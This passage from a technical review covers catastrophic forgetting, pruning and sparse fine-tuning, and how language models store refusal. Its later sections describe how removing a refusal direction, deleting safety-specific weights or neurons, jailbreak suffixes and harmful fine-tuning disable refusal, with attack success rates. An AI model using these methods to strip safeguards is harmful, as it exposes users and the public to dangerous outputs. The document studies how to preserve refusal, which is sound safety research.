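The sum runs over all features, including i itself. For the earlier example of "curved" at (1, 0) and "yellow" at (0.6, 0.8), both capacities are 1/1.36, or about 0.74. If "curved" fades to (0.5, 0), its capacity falls to 0.41 and that of "yellow" rises to 0.92. If the two vectors were at right angles, fading would leave both capacities at 1 until one vector vanished. In a case this small, the measure understates how well the two features can be separated, because a corrected readout can still separate them.

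Now let the model train on a new task with target y and a squared-error loss. On average, each step of size η moves a feature vector by

Δφᵢ = −η × (average of (ŷ − y)·fᵢ) × w

If a feature is never active in the new task, fᵢ is always zero and its vector doesn't change. In this model, therefore, if two tasks share no features, training on one doesn't change the other's features. One exception is weight decay, a common training option that shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so can weaken a feature that the new task never uses.

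Training on a new task can change the features it shares with an old one. Suppose a feature is always active at 1, no other feature is active, and the probe currently outputs 1. If the new task also requires 1, the error is zero and nothing moves. If the feature is irrelevant to the new task and the target is 0, the average in the formula is 1. If the feature's role has reversed and the target is −1, the average is 2, so the initial push is twice as large. Masip and colleagues therefore describe strongly active features with conflicting roles as the worst case.

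Their experiments only partly support this. The model had to fit 80 features into 20 dimensions and learned five tasks in turn, with new probes for each task. When tasks shared no features, there was almost no forgetting. When they shared all of them, the model lost an average of 0.33 of its old performance if the features had opposite roles in the new task and 0.21 if they had the same roles. The loss was highest, at 0.36, when the old features were active but irrelevant to the new task. One possible reason is that the formula does not include the old task's targets. A conflict between roles matters only if the new probe starts by reading the feature in the old way, and a fresh probe can learn the opposite sign without the feature changing. But nothing in the new task rewards keeping an irrelevant feature readable.

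If this model applies to refusal, a feature that marks requests as harmful should change little during training on data that never activates it. Training on harmful questions with compliant answers activates the feature constantly and teaches the network to respond to it by complying instead of refusing. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that harmful fine-tuning data weakened refusal much more than harmless data did, though fine-tuning can change a language model's answers in many other ways.

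As Masip and colleagues added probes, forgetting got worse, with old features overlapping more and fading. A feature that is irrelevant to the new task can avoid much of the pressure to change if its vector is at right angles to every probe. In a 20-dimensional layer, one probe leaves 19 dimensions for such vectors, and five independent probes leave 15.

Depth had an even stronger effect. The researchers added layers with no nonlinear function between them, so the deeper models could compute only what the shallow one could. In the deeper models, training on tasks with shared but irrelevant features almost wiped out the capacity of the old features. Even tasks with separate features caused some forgetting, apparently because the old vectors grew longer, which made the old probes inaccurate.

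Masip and colleagues suggest that fading is the more likely kind of damage in a deep network because any single layer can cause it, whereas all the layers have to stay coordinated to preserve a feature's direction. Small losses also multiply. If each of ten layers passed on 95% of a feature's strength, about 60% would be left at the end. An encoding that runs through many layers in sequence is distributed, but it depends on every layer, like the ten pathways that must all work.

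### A small vision model

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance, so Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer and then tried to recover its features. A vision transformer processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. This one had six layers and learned to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. It learned two classes at a time, first dogs and trucks, then cats and automobiles, and so on, with a separate output layer for each pair.

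To follow features through the five stages, the researchers trained a crosscoder on the activations of all five versions of the model. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that finds one shared list of features and gives each feature a separate vector for each version. The researchers then picked the five most important features for each task, judged by how well each one predicted the right class and how heavily the output layer relied on it.

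Accuracy on each old task fell as training continued. The important features became weaker and the old output layers picked up less of them, but the features did not overlap much more than before. All of these features stayed active on the new tasks. Many seemed to represent backgrounds such as asphalt or grass, which occur in pictures of almost anything and do little to distinguish the new classes. These resemble the shared but irrelevant features that did worst in the toy model.

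Masip and colleagues built new output layers from the current feature vectors, weighting each by its original importance. This should have restored accuracy if the old output layers' only problem was that they used outdated directions. Accuracy recovered for the first task, which shared features with the second, but only marginally for the others. They concluded that fading was the main cause of the lost accuracy. The test depends on the crosscoder having found the right features, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

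When one output layer covered all the classes learned so far, features kept more of their strength but overlapped more than they did with separate output layers. The paper's derivation partly explains this difference. With a shared output layer, every new example also trains the model not to predict the old classes, which pushes active features away from the old readouts. The damage also varied by layer, which a single accuracy figure would not show. With separate output layers, features in two earlier layers gained strength and capacity, while those near the output lost both.

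### Why weak features go first

Wasilewski and colleagues studied which features fade, using a nonlinear network with known features. To generate the data, a fixed random network turned a short list of feature activations into a signal of 2,000 numbers, and a fixed rule assigned each example to a class. A second network learned to predict the class from the signal. In two of the settings, there were 50 features but the signal had to pass through a layer of only nine or five numbers, so the features had to overlap.

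The network learned a series of tasks, each with its own set of features. It trained with replay, which mixes a small stock of old examples into each new batch. Replay is the standard defence against catastrophic forgetting, and researchers were already using versions of it, called rehearsal, around 1990.

The researchers had made the data themselves, so they could feed in the signal for one feature alone and record the vector it produced in the narrow layer. The vector's length, R, is the feature's strength. They measured the feature's overlap, S, by projecting every other feature's vector onto the direction of this one, squaring the results and adding them up. For "curved" in the two-neuron example, R is 1 and S is 0.6², or 0.36.

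These two numbers determine the allocated capacity of Masip and colleagues' model. Substituting them into its formula gives

C = R² / (R² + S)

Features that are both weak and highly overlapped therefore have the least capacity. In Wasilewski and colleagues' experiments, these features also lost strength fastest. Strong features lasted even when they overlapped heavily with others, and extra overlap made little difference to them or went with slightly better retention. At the same strength and overlap, newly learned features were more vulnerable than older ones.

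In these experiments, greater overlap did not always lead to more forgetting. When each input contained fewer active features, the features overlapped more, but the network also tended to represent them more strongly. Overlap dipped briefly at the start of each new task and then rose again.

French noted that an ordinary network forgets an association as quickly after 1,000 training cycles as after 100. Once the output error is close to zero, more of the same training changes the weights very little, so it probably does little to strengthen the association. Activation sharpening keeps changing the weights after that point, and French hoped that this would make well-practised associations harder to lose.

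The finding about weak features comes from a fitted equation, which is its main limitation. Wasilewski and colleagues searched among polynomial terms up to the tenth degree for a formula that predicts the change in R from R, S and the time since the feature first appeared. The selected terms varied between runs, but the main effects kept the same direction. Nobody strengthened a chosen feature to see whether it lasted longer, so the apparent effect of strength could be due to something else, such as how useful the feature is to the classifier.

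Replay also regularly reinforced the old features, which would not happen to refusal during a customer's fine-tuning. Every feature was equally rare, so the results don't cover one rare feature among many common ones. The outcome was the length of a vector rather than the network's accuracy on old tasks, and the two can move in opposite directions.

### Lost features and lost readouts

Masip and colleagues found such a case. When successive tasks used the same features in the same roles, the old probes lost 0.21 of their performance even though the feature vectors had grown about 44% longer. The probes were calibrated for the shorter vectors, so their outputs were now too large. In this case, a newly fitted linear readout recovered almost all of the lost performance.

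| Relation between old and new tasks | Loss with the old readout | Loss with a new readout |
|---|---|---|
| All features shared, same roles | 0.21 | almost 0 |
| Half the features shared, roles unrelated | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| All features shared, opposite roles | 0.33 | 0.16 |

In the last two rows, about half of the apparent forgetting came from the readout. The rest was a real loss, because no linear readout of that layer could recover it. This loss occurred in the bottom row even though the features had become stronger and gained capacity on average. Training had rearranged the vectors so that different features now interfered with one another, and the old task had depended on the previous arrangement. So allocated capacity, though useful, misses some damage.

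Readouts are easy to repair because they are small. In the toy model, a probe has 20 weights, while the matrix of feature vectors has 1,600. In the vision transformer, an output layer for one pair of classes needs about 256 weights for its 128 inputs. Repairing a readout requires only enough examples to fit its weights, and the rest of the network can stay frozen. Rebuilding a feature means changing earlier layers, which may disturb everything else that depends on them.

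Researchers in the 1980s had already noticed that networks sometimes forgot less than they seemed to. French's review describes how Hetherington and Seidenberg measured the time a network took to relearn material that it seemed to have lost completely. The network often relearned it very quickly. Later work found cases in which relearning was slow.

However, fast relearning is weaker evidence that only the readout was damaged when the whole network is free to change. Hinton and his co-authors added noise to every connection of the middle units in their word network. The trace formula gives the average increase in loss from this kind of random damage. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%, and retraining then raised it much faster than the original training had from the same level. Even words left out of the retraining improved, because all the words shared the same weights and retraining removed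 noise from all of those weights. The damage was not confined to the readout, but the weights were still close to a good solution.

When a language model starts refusing harmful requests again after a few examples, its feature for those requests may have survived intact while the readout became misaligned with it. Alternatively, the feature may have been damaged but stayed close enough to its original form for the examples to repair it. Freezing the earlier layers and fitting only a new readout would help distinguish these cases.

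## Pruning, lottery tickets and sparse updates

Many trained networks work almost as well after most of their weights are removed. This shows that a small fraction of the weights can be enough, but not that the original network kept what it had learned only in that fraction. It also reveals little about how well the knowledge would survive further training. Compactness can even help prevent forgetting if later training doesn't change the weights an old task uses.

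### Lottery tickets

The simplest way to prune a network is magnitude pruning, which sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. By 2018, researchers could remove more than 90% of some networks' weights without harming accuracy. But when they trained the smaller network from the start, it usually did worse than the original. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the smaller network could learn just as well if it began with the right values. Their procedure had five steps:

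1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest 20% of the weights in each layer (10% in the output layer).
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train the smaller network, then return to step 3 to shrink it further.

A "winning ticket" is a smaller network that learns at least as fast and as well as the original. In one experiment, the original network had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. After about seven rounds of pruning, with 21% of its weights remaining, the network reached its lowest error on held-out images 38% sooner than the original. With 3.6% remaining, or fewer than 10,000 weights, it still matched the original. The starting values mattered too, since when Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random values, accuracy began to fall below the original's with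 21% of the weights remaining.

So fewer than 10,000 weights are enough to learn this task, but the original trained network didn't necessarily store its knowledge of digits in those weights alone. The winning ticket was trained separately and ended with its own values, and the other 96% of the original's weights may have held copies or extra detail. If a network has two pathways that can each do the job, pruning can remove either one and show that a single pathway is enough. Frankle and Carbin suggested that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights, but they called this an untested conjecture.

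### What deletion can reveal

The quadratic damage formula shows why pruning is a poor test of how well an encoding survives further training. Deleting a weight of size w moves it by w, so the damage is about ½Fw², where F is the curvature along that weight. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, so it moves them only a short distance, but further training can move the same weights much farther. For a weight of 0.01 with a curvature of 100, deletion does ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005 of damage, while further training that moves the weight by 0.2 does 2, four hundred times as much.

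Deletion is better suited to showing what a network currently relies on. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) switched off neurons in image classifiers, or groups of neurons that apply one filter across the image. They scored each for selectivity, from 0 if its average activity was the same for every class to 1 if it responded to only one class. Switching off highly selective neurons, which look like compact encodings of their classes, did no more harm than switching off others. The correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095 in a digit classifier and −0.428 in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Finding a neuron that responds to one concept is therefore weak evidence that the network depends on that neuron.

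When Morcos and colleagues switched off increasing numbers of neurons, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. They also tested dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons at each training step and so encourages redundancy. Networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels lost little accuracy until the share switched off exceeded the share used in training, then deteriorated quickly. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that such a network makes only as many copies of its information as it needs to withstand dropout. Other training methods that create redundancy by removing components may have the same limit.

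Average accuracy can also hide concentrated losses. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.68% to 72.60%, but 637 classes gained or lost accuracy significantly relative to the average, and the most common prediction changed for 10.27% of the test images. These were mostly difficult images, and the unpruned networks classified only 39.81% of a sample of them correctly. Human reviewers judged that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images.

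Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning does the most harm on rare and unusual examples. Some of the changed predictions were not real losses, because 20% of the affected images had wrong or inadequate labels. The pruned networks may also never have learned the missing distinctions, rather than forgotten them, because pruning happened during training. Still, a safety behaviour that matters on few inputs could disappear without much effect on a general test score.

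The same experiments included quantisation, which rounds every weight to a coarser value. Like further training, it changes many weights slightly, but the changes aren't meant to improve performance on a task. Hooker and colleagues found that its effects were less uneven than those of heavy pruning, but the networks they compared differed in average accuracy. Pruning 30% of the weights and one kind of 8-bit rounding both left accuracy at 76.46%, but the rounding significantly affected 119 classes and the pruning 68.

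### Separate weights for each task

Pruning can also free weights for learning new tasks. In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) trained a network on one task, deleted the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer, and retrained the rest to recover the lost accuracy. They then froze the remaining weights and trained the deleted ones, starting from zero, on the next task. Repeating this gives each task its own weights. If pruning removes 75% of the available weights after each task, the first task keeps 25% of the network and the second keeps 18.75%, which leaves 56.25% for later tasks.

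Mallya and Lazebnik started with an ImageNet classifier and added three tasks: recognising birds, cars and flowers. Pruning 75% of the weights raised the ImageNet error from 28.42% to 30.87%, where it stayed as the network learned the new tasks. An earlier method, which trained the network to keep reproducing its old outputs, ended with an ImageNet error of 39.23%. Pruning only 50% at the start raised the ImageNet error only to 29.33% but left fewer weights free for the new tasks, so the error on cars was 18.08% instead of 15.75%.

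PackNet stores a mask for each task that records which weights the task uses, and it switches off the others when the network performs that task. Freezing the old weights is not enough to protect an old task, because new weights feed into the same activations. Suppose an output is 2a + wb, where the weight 2 is frozen and pruning has set w to zero. If a new task trains w to −3, then for a = b = 1 the output changes from 2 to −1, even though the frozen weight has not changed. Masking w restores the old output. Changes to unfrozen weights may help explain why freezing safety-critical weights gave Wei and colleagues so little protection.

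PackNet makes each new task use all the weights of the earlier ones. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks*, instead let each task select the old weights that help it. Every weight has a score, which training adjusts along with the weight itself, and a task uses the weights with the highest scores in each layer. The update rule is

θ ← θ − η · g ⊙ (1 − M)

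Here θ is the list of weights, η is the step size, g is the gradient, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. M is 1 for each weight that an earlier task uses and 0 for the rest, so weights with M = 1 never change.

On three series of image tasks, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on old tasks by an average of 17 to 45 percentage points. Kang and colleagues' method and PackNet caused no such loss. But on the longest series, with 100 tasks, PackNet averaged only 30.7% accuracy, below ordinary fine-tuning's 44.5%, probably because the earlier tasks left too few free weights for the later ones. Kang and colleagues' method reached 87.3% when each task used 5% of the weights, and 79.0% when each used 70%.

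Compactness protects old tasks here because it leaves weights free for new ones and the training procedure freezes the rest. Refusal is harder to protect this way because both methods need to know which task an input belongs to. A harmful request arrives without a task label, and refusal has to work during every task, including those a customer adds later. An attacker who controls the training can also unfreeze the old weights.

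### When the new update is sparse

The number of weights an old feature uses is separate from the number a new update changes. If an update changes a random 1% of a model's weights, it changes on average 1% of the weights behind any feature, whether the feature uses 100 weights or 100,000. But there is a 37% chance that none of the smaller feature's weights will change, and almost no chance of this for the larger one.

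A sparse update does less damage on average than a dense one only if it is shorter or avoids the weights that matter to old behaviour. Suppose an update of total length η changes m of a model's n weights, chosen at random, each by η/√m, up or down at random. A given weight changes with probability m/n, and its squared change is then η²/m, so its average squared change is η²/n whatever the value of m. The average damage is therefore η² × trace(F)/2n, the same as for a dense random update of that length.

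In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose where to update the model. They replaced part of one middle layer of a language model with 1.3 billion weights with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of trainable numbers. For each token, the model performs four lookups. Each lookup finds the 32 slots whose keys best match the current activation and combines their values.

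Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, so training every slot that a new fact uses would still disturb old knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore ranked slots by a score borrowed from document search:

score = (the slot's share of lookups in the current batch) × log[(B + 1)/(b + 1)]

B is the number of background batches of ordinary text (1,000 in the main experiments), and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that receives 1% of the current lookups scores about 0.046 if nine background batches used it, and zero if all of them did. Training then changes only the values of the top-ranked slots and freezes the rest of the model.

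The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, updating 500 slots at a time. They measured forgetting on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, where the score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. For these figures, each method used the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that suited it best, but the sparse method also forgot less when all three used the same one.

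The most informative comparison changed how the researchers chose slots while keeping the number of slots fixed. When they ranked slots only by use in the current batch, ignoring use on background data, the model learned about as well but forgot more. The ranking method affected both learning and forgetting more when only 50 slots were chosen. Fine-tuning every weight of the model with the memory layer caused much more forgetting, so the memory layer did not protect old knowledge by itself.

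Facts were spread over more slots than had to be trained to teach them. Typically, 100 to 500 slots were active both in every training paraphrase of a fact and when the model answered the question about it. A fact about a swimmer's ban had 477 such slots, but training 25 was enough for the model to answer correctly.

The background text also determines what the method protects. Forgetting increased when Lin and colleagues replaced the ordinary text with the trivia questions. Ordinary text may contain few requests that a model should refuse. If so, slots important to refusal would look rarely used and remain open to change. Protecting refusal would probably require including harmful requests in the background text. The published tests cover only factual questions, and it is unknown whether refusal would use such slots at all.

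In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion weights. Sparse updates again caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, which consistently made the model worse at school mathematics. The researchers did not compare sparse updates with LoRA. A second way of scoring memory slots did better on one set of questions and slightly worse on another, so the best rule for selecting slots seems to depend on the data.

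### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model usually generates its own answers and is trained to favor those that score well. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training. They counted training on pairs of better and worse answers as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights effectively unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

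These updates changed relatively few weights but were not low-rank. In the four models checked, the average rank of the update matrices was over 99% of the maximum. Mukherjee and colleagues also point out that a sparse update does not make the resulting model sparse.

They then extended the lottery ticket experiment by returning to the starting model and repeating the training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. In two tests, every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value after full training, and average scores were 1.6 and 2.4 points higher. A winning ticket only has to match the original network's performance, whereas this procedure almost reproduced the network itself. But the researchers needed the fully trained model to know which weights to train.

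Later work traced much of the sparsity to rounding. Models often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which rounding can erase a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small steps add up, so the 16-bit value changes after about 26 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same 16-bit value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern, with little sparsity in 32-bit weights and the most in 8-bit weights.

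In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reran their reinforcement learning with 32-bit numbers. Performance was identical, but the updates were no longer sparse. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the unchanged weights again, in newer models, with a test suited to 16-bit rounding.

| Measurement | Unchanged by reinforcement learning | Unchanged by supervised fine-tuning |
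|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, whole training run, ignoring changes up to 0.00001 | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues, whole training run, 16-bit values | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky, one training step, 16-bit values | about 99% | – |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, whole training run, 32-bit values | none | – |

Rounding doesn't explain everything, because the visible changes also fall in similar places from run to run. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that others had trained from the same starting point with different data and methods. In one weight matrix, an average of 58% of the weights changed by at least one of two runs were changed by both, against 43% expected by chance. The changes tended to fall outside the weights that contribute most to a matrix's largest singular values, whereas changes from supervised fine-tuning were concentrated in those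 weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that updates spread to more weights as training continues.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might preserve old abilities better because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues' results point to a different cause. They trained a small network to recognise clothing and to classify digits as odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the task had many equally good solutions. They used KL divergence to measure how far the network's output probabilities on the digits had moved from their original values. This distance explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot the clothing task. In language models, the same measure on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

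Measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% in the small network. Even the measure weighted by Fisher information explained just 58%, so the quadratic formula that fit closely in Batra and colleagues' experiments may not fit accuracy or larger updates as closely.

The training answers mattered more than the algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a network on the correct labels closest to its original outputs, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of its weights unchanged. Training on answers the model was already likely to give may therefore cause both sparse updates and low forgetting.

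What a model learns through a sparse update may be easier to lose. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) describes a test that randomly undid part of the updates from supervised fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning performed about as well with part of the update missing, and undoing a small amount helped. Performance after reinforcement learning got steadily worse as more of the update was undone. The researchers suspect that later supervised fine-tuning overwrites what reinforcement learning has taught because supervised updates are much larger. Refusal learned through reinforcement learning could be vulnerable in the same way, though these experiments tested reasoning.

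## How compactly language models store refusal

Researchers can stop most refusals in the chat models they have examined by disabling a small part of the network, whether they measure that part in directions, weights or neurons. But refusal also depends on components that serve ordinary abilities, which makes it hard to protect during further training.

### From one direction to several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average activations of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, on harmful and harmless requests. In each model, the difference between the two averages gave a direction that controlled refusal. Removing this direction from the activations led the model to answer many harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits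 of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

The researchers also built the removal into the weights. This makes only a rank-one change to each affected matrix, but those matrices are spread throughout the network. In the largest model of each of five families, scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

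Some of the altered models still refused many requests. The altered Llama-2 chat model with 70 billion weights gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), but to only 4.4% with Meta's default prompt, which contains safety guidelines. A system prompt made little difference to Qwen models, so the Llama models may have another mechanism for refusal that Meta's prompt activates. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and note that the direction could represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

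Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions to control refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. Removing these directions caused, on average, a 40% smaller drop in TruthfulQA scores than removing the older difference-in-means direction, which probably included some content unrelated to refusal.

They also found cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested. A cone contains all the combinations of a few perpendicular directions with weights of zero or more. Removing any direction in the cone stops refusal, and adding it causes refusal.

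Researchers could find a cone of refusal directions even if the model used only one direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two activations exceeds 1.2, and harmful requests produce (1, 1) while harmless ones produce (0, 0). Removing either activation from a harmful request leaves a sum of 1, so the model answers. Adding 1.41 to either activation on a harmless request makes the model refuse. Every mixture of these two activation directions has the same effects, so they form a two-dimensional cone, although refusal depends only on the direction (1, 1).

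Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test. They call two directions representationally independent if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected across the layers. Perpendicular directions can fail this test because later layers may mix them. Several refusal directions passed, which is better evidence for multiple refusal mechanisms than the existence of a cone.

However, these directions don't seem to serve as backups for one another, since removing any one direction in a cone is enough to stop refusal. Coalson and Hong's results also suggested this.

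Different kinds of refusal may also depend on some of the same features, so damage to those features could weaken every kind at once. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, but steering the model along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all 11 kinds, with other features shaping the style of each.

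### What the 3% figure measures

Wei and colleagues' figures of about 3% of weights and 2.5% of ranks depend on how they separated safety from general ability. They scored each weight on two datasets, one of refusals and one of helpful answers to ordinary instructions, and counted only the weights that mattered mainly for refusals. For ranks, they found the directions in each matrix that mattered most for refusals and subtracted any overlap with the directions that mattered for ordinary answers.

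Deleting the weights that mattered most for refusals, including those that ordinary answers also needed, lowered average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to about 35%. Removing only the most important rank for refusals lowered it to 38%. Removing ranks while keeping the part that ordinary answers also needed could raise the attack success rate to 71% with accuracy still at 58%.

So the 3% figure covers only the part of the refusal mechanism that the model uses for little else. To refuse, the model also has to understand a request, recognise that it is harmful and compose a reply, and it uses many of the weights involved for other tasks too. These shared weights were more common in attention layers than in feedforward layers, which contain most of the neurons.

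Information about harmfulness is spread much more widely through the smaller Llama-2 chat model than the weights that Wei and colleagues isolated. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and more than half of the classifiers could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But when both methods left the model with the same general accuracy, pruning the heads with the best classifiers weakened refusal less than deleting the isolated weights did. A head can therefore carry information about harm without contributing much to refusal.

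Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that added most to the refusal direction when a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights read a harmful request. A jailbreak suffix, a string of characters placed after the request, shifted these heads' attention away from the request and sharply reduced what they added to the refusal direction. The analysis covered only one suffix in one model, and it doesn't show that the eight heads would be enough to produce a refusal by themselves.

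### Refusal as a yes-or-no decision

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) suggests why refusal might need so few components. A model that can carry out a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between answering and refusing, and to give it a few standard refusals. A choice between two options should need only a small part of the network.

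They tested this by scoring whole neurons and channels, which they call units, instead of single weights, as Wei and colleagues had. In the smaller Llama-2 chat model, they classed 1.3% of units as important only for safety and 13.3% as important only for general ability. Another 14.8% seemed important for neither, and the remaining roughly 71% served both.

Deleting the safety-only units raised the attack success rate from 18% to 84% without a system prompt, but only from 3% to 19% with one. In a Llama-3 model with eight billion weights, deleting 1.4% of units raised the rate from 29% to 93% without a system prompt and from 2% to 80% with one. General accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the first model and 3.6 points in the Llama-3 model.

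The boundaries between the groups depend partly on the researchers' choices, because they tried several deletion sizes and kept the ones that best separated the two abilities. The groups are also not fully exclusive, since deleting the units classed as important only for general ability raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 18% to 48% without a prompt.

The hypothesis mainly concerns how models respond to direct harmful requests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cautions that finding localised refusal components does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to a finished model.

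### Does freezing the critical parts protect refusal?

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the most safety-relevant weights gave little protection during fine-tuning, but Li and Kim report that freezing the right units preserves refusal. Among other tests, both fine-tuned the same Llama-2 chat model on harmless examples from Alpaca, then counted how many replies to harmful requests contained no standard refusal phrase.

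Wei and colleagues froze about 10% to 67% of the model's individual weights. In one setting, Li and Kim froze the safety-only units plus the most safety-related shared units, with the latter making up another 6% of the model. In their other setting, they froze all the safety-only and shared units, which together make up 72% to 87% of the model. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning.

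| Study and model | Fine-tuning data | Nothing frozen | 7–10% frozen | 67–87% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 10 Alpaca examples | 53% | 52% | 23% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 100 Alpaca examples | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| Li and Kim, Llama-2-7B | All of Alpaca (52,000 examples) | 5.3% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Li and Kim, Llama-2-7B | Dolly, another instruction dataset | 11.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
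| Li and Kim, Llama-3-8B | Dolly | 61.2% | 51.4% | 40.6% |
| Li and Kim, Mistral-7B | All of Alpaca | 89.6% | 74.0% | 72.2% |

Dataset size is a poor measure of an attack's strength, which also depends on the size of the training steps and the number of passes over the data. Li and Kim rely on dataset size when they present their method as far more robust because it withstood training on all of Alpaca, while the earlier one failed after as few as 50 examples. Their training did much less damage than the earlier study's. With nothing frozen, 52,000 examples raised the attack success rate to 5.3%, whereas 100 examples in the earlier study raised it to 94%.

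The share of the increase that freezing prevented is a fairer comparison. For Llama-2 and Dolly, freezing about 7% of the model prevented 70% of the increase. For Llama-3 and Dolly, where the increase was five times as large, the same setting prevented 16%, and freezing most of the model prevented 35%. In Wei and colleagues' test with 100 examples, freezing two thirds of the weights prevented only 5%. Freezing therefore seems to help most when the damage is mild.

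That may not explain the whole disagreement. With ten Alpaca examples, freezing 10% of the weights prevented almost none of a 53-point increase, while in Llama-3 freezing a similar share of units prevented a sixth of a 60-point increase. Freezing whole neurons may work better, but the models and data also differed. Li and Kim also froze the first 12 layers of Llama-3 to save computation. This comparison is not enough to support their conclusion that the neuron is the basic unit of safety.

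The positive result for Llama-2 is still reasonably strong. The partly frozen models were trained for twice as long, so they learned the new data at least as well as the others, and weaker learning does not explain why their refusal survived. Their scores on ten general tests did not fall either.

They also tested on a second set of harmful requests, HEx-PHI. This was a useful check because the table's AdvBench results probably include requests that had been used to identify the safety units. They identified the units with 420 AdvBench requests, and their percentages suggest that they tested on all 520. On HEx-PHI, training Llama-2 on Alpaca raised the rate of unsafe answers from 2.4% to 18.4%. Freezing the smaller set of units limited it to 12.1%, and freezing the larger set to 7.9%.

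Which units they froze also made some difference. When they froze 28.1% of the model, their selection kept the HEx-PHI rate at 8.2%, compared with 12.1% for a block of layers recommended by earlier research. They also point out that LoRA weakened refusal more than full fine-tuning did, even though it trains few parameters. This is weaker evidence, because a LoRA update can change the effective weights of safety-critical neurons.

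Li and Kim's results also show that freezing only the components whose deletion disables refusal may not be enough to preserve it. They make this point about an earlier method that looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal breaks refusal. In their own tests on Llama-2, protection improved as they froze more shared units, until the frozen shared units made up about 9% of the model's units. Freezing more than that helped little.

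### Testing for a safety subspace

Developers could also try to protect refusal by preventing fine-tuning from changing a "safety subspace", a set of directions in weight space that matter for safety and little else. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They took the difference between each model's weights before and after alignment and used the strongest directions in that difference as the candidate subspace. They also ran their tests on versions of the models that they had trained only on safe responses.

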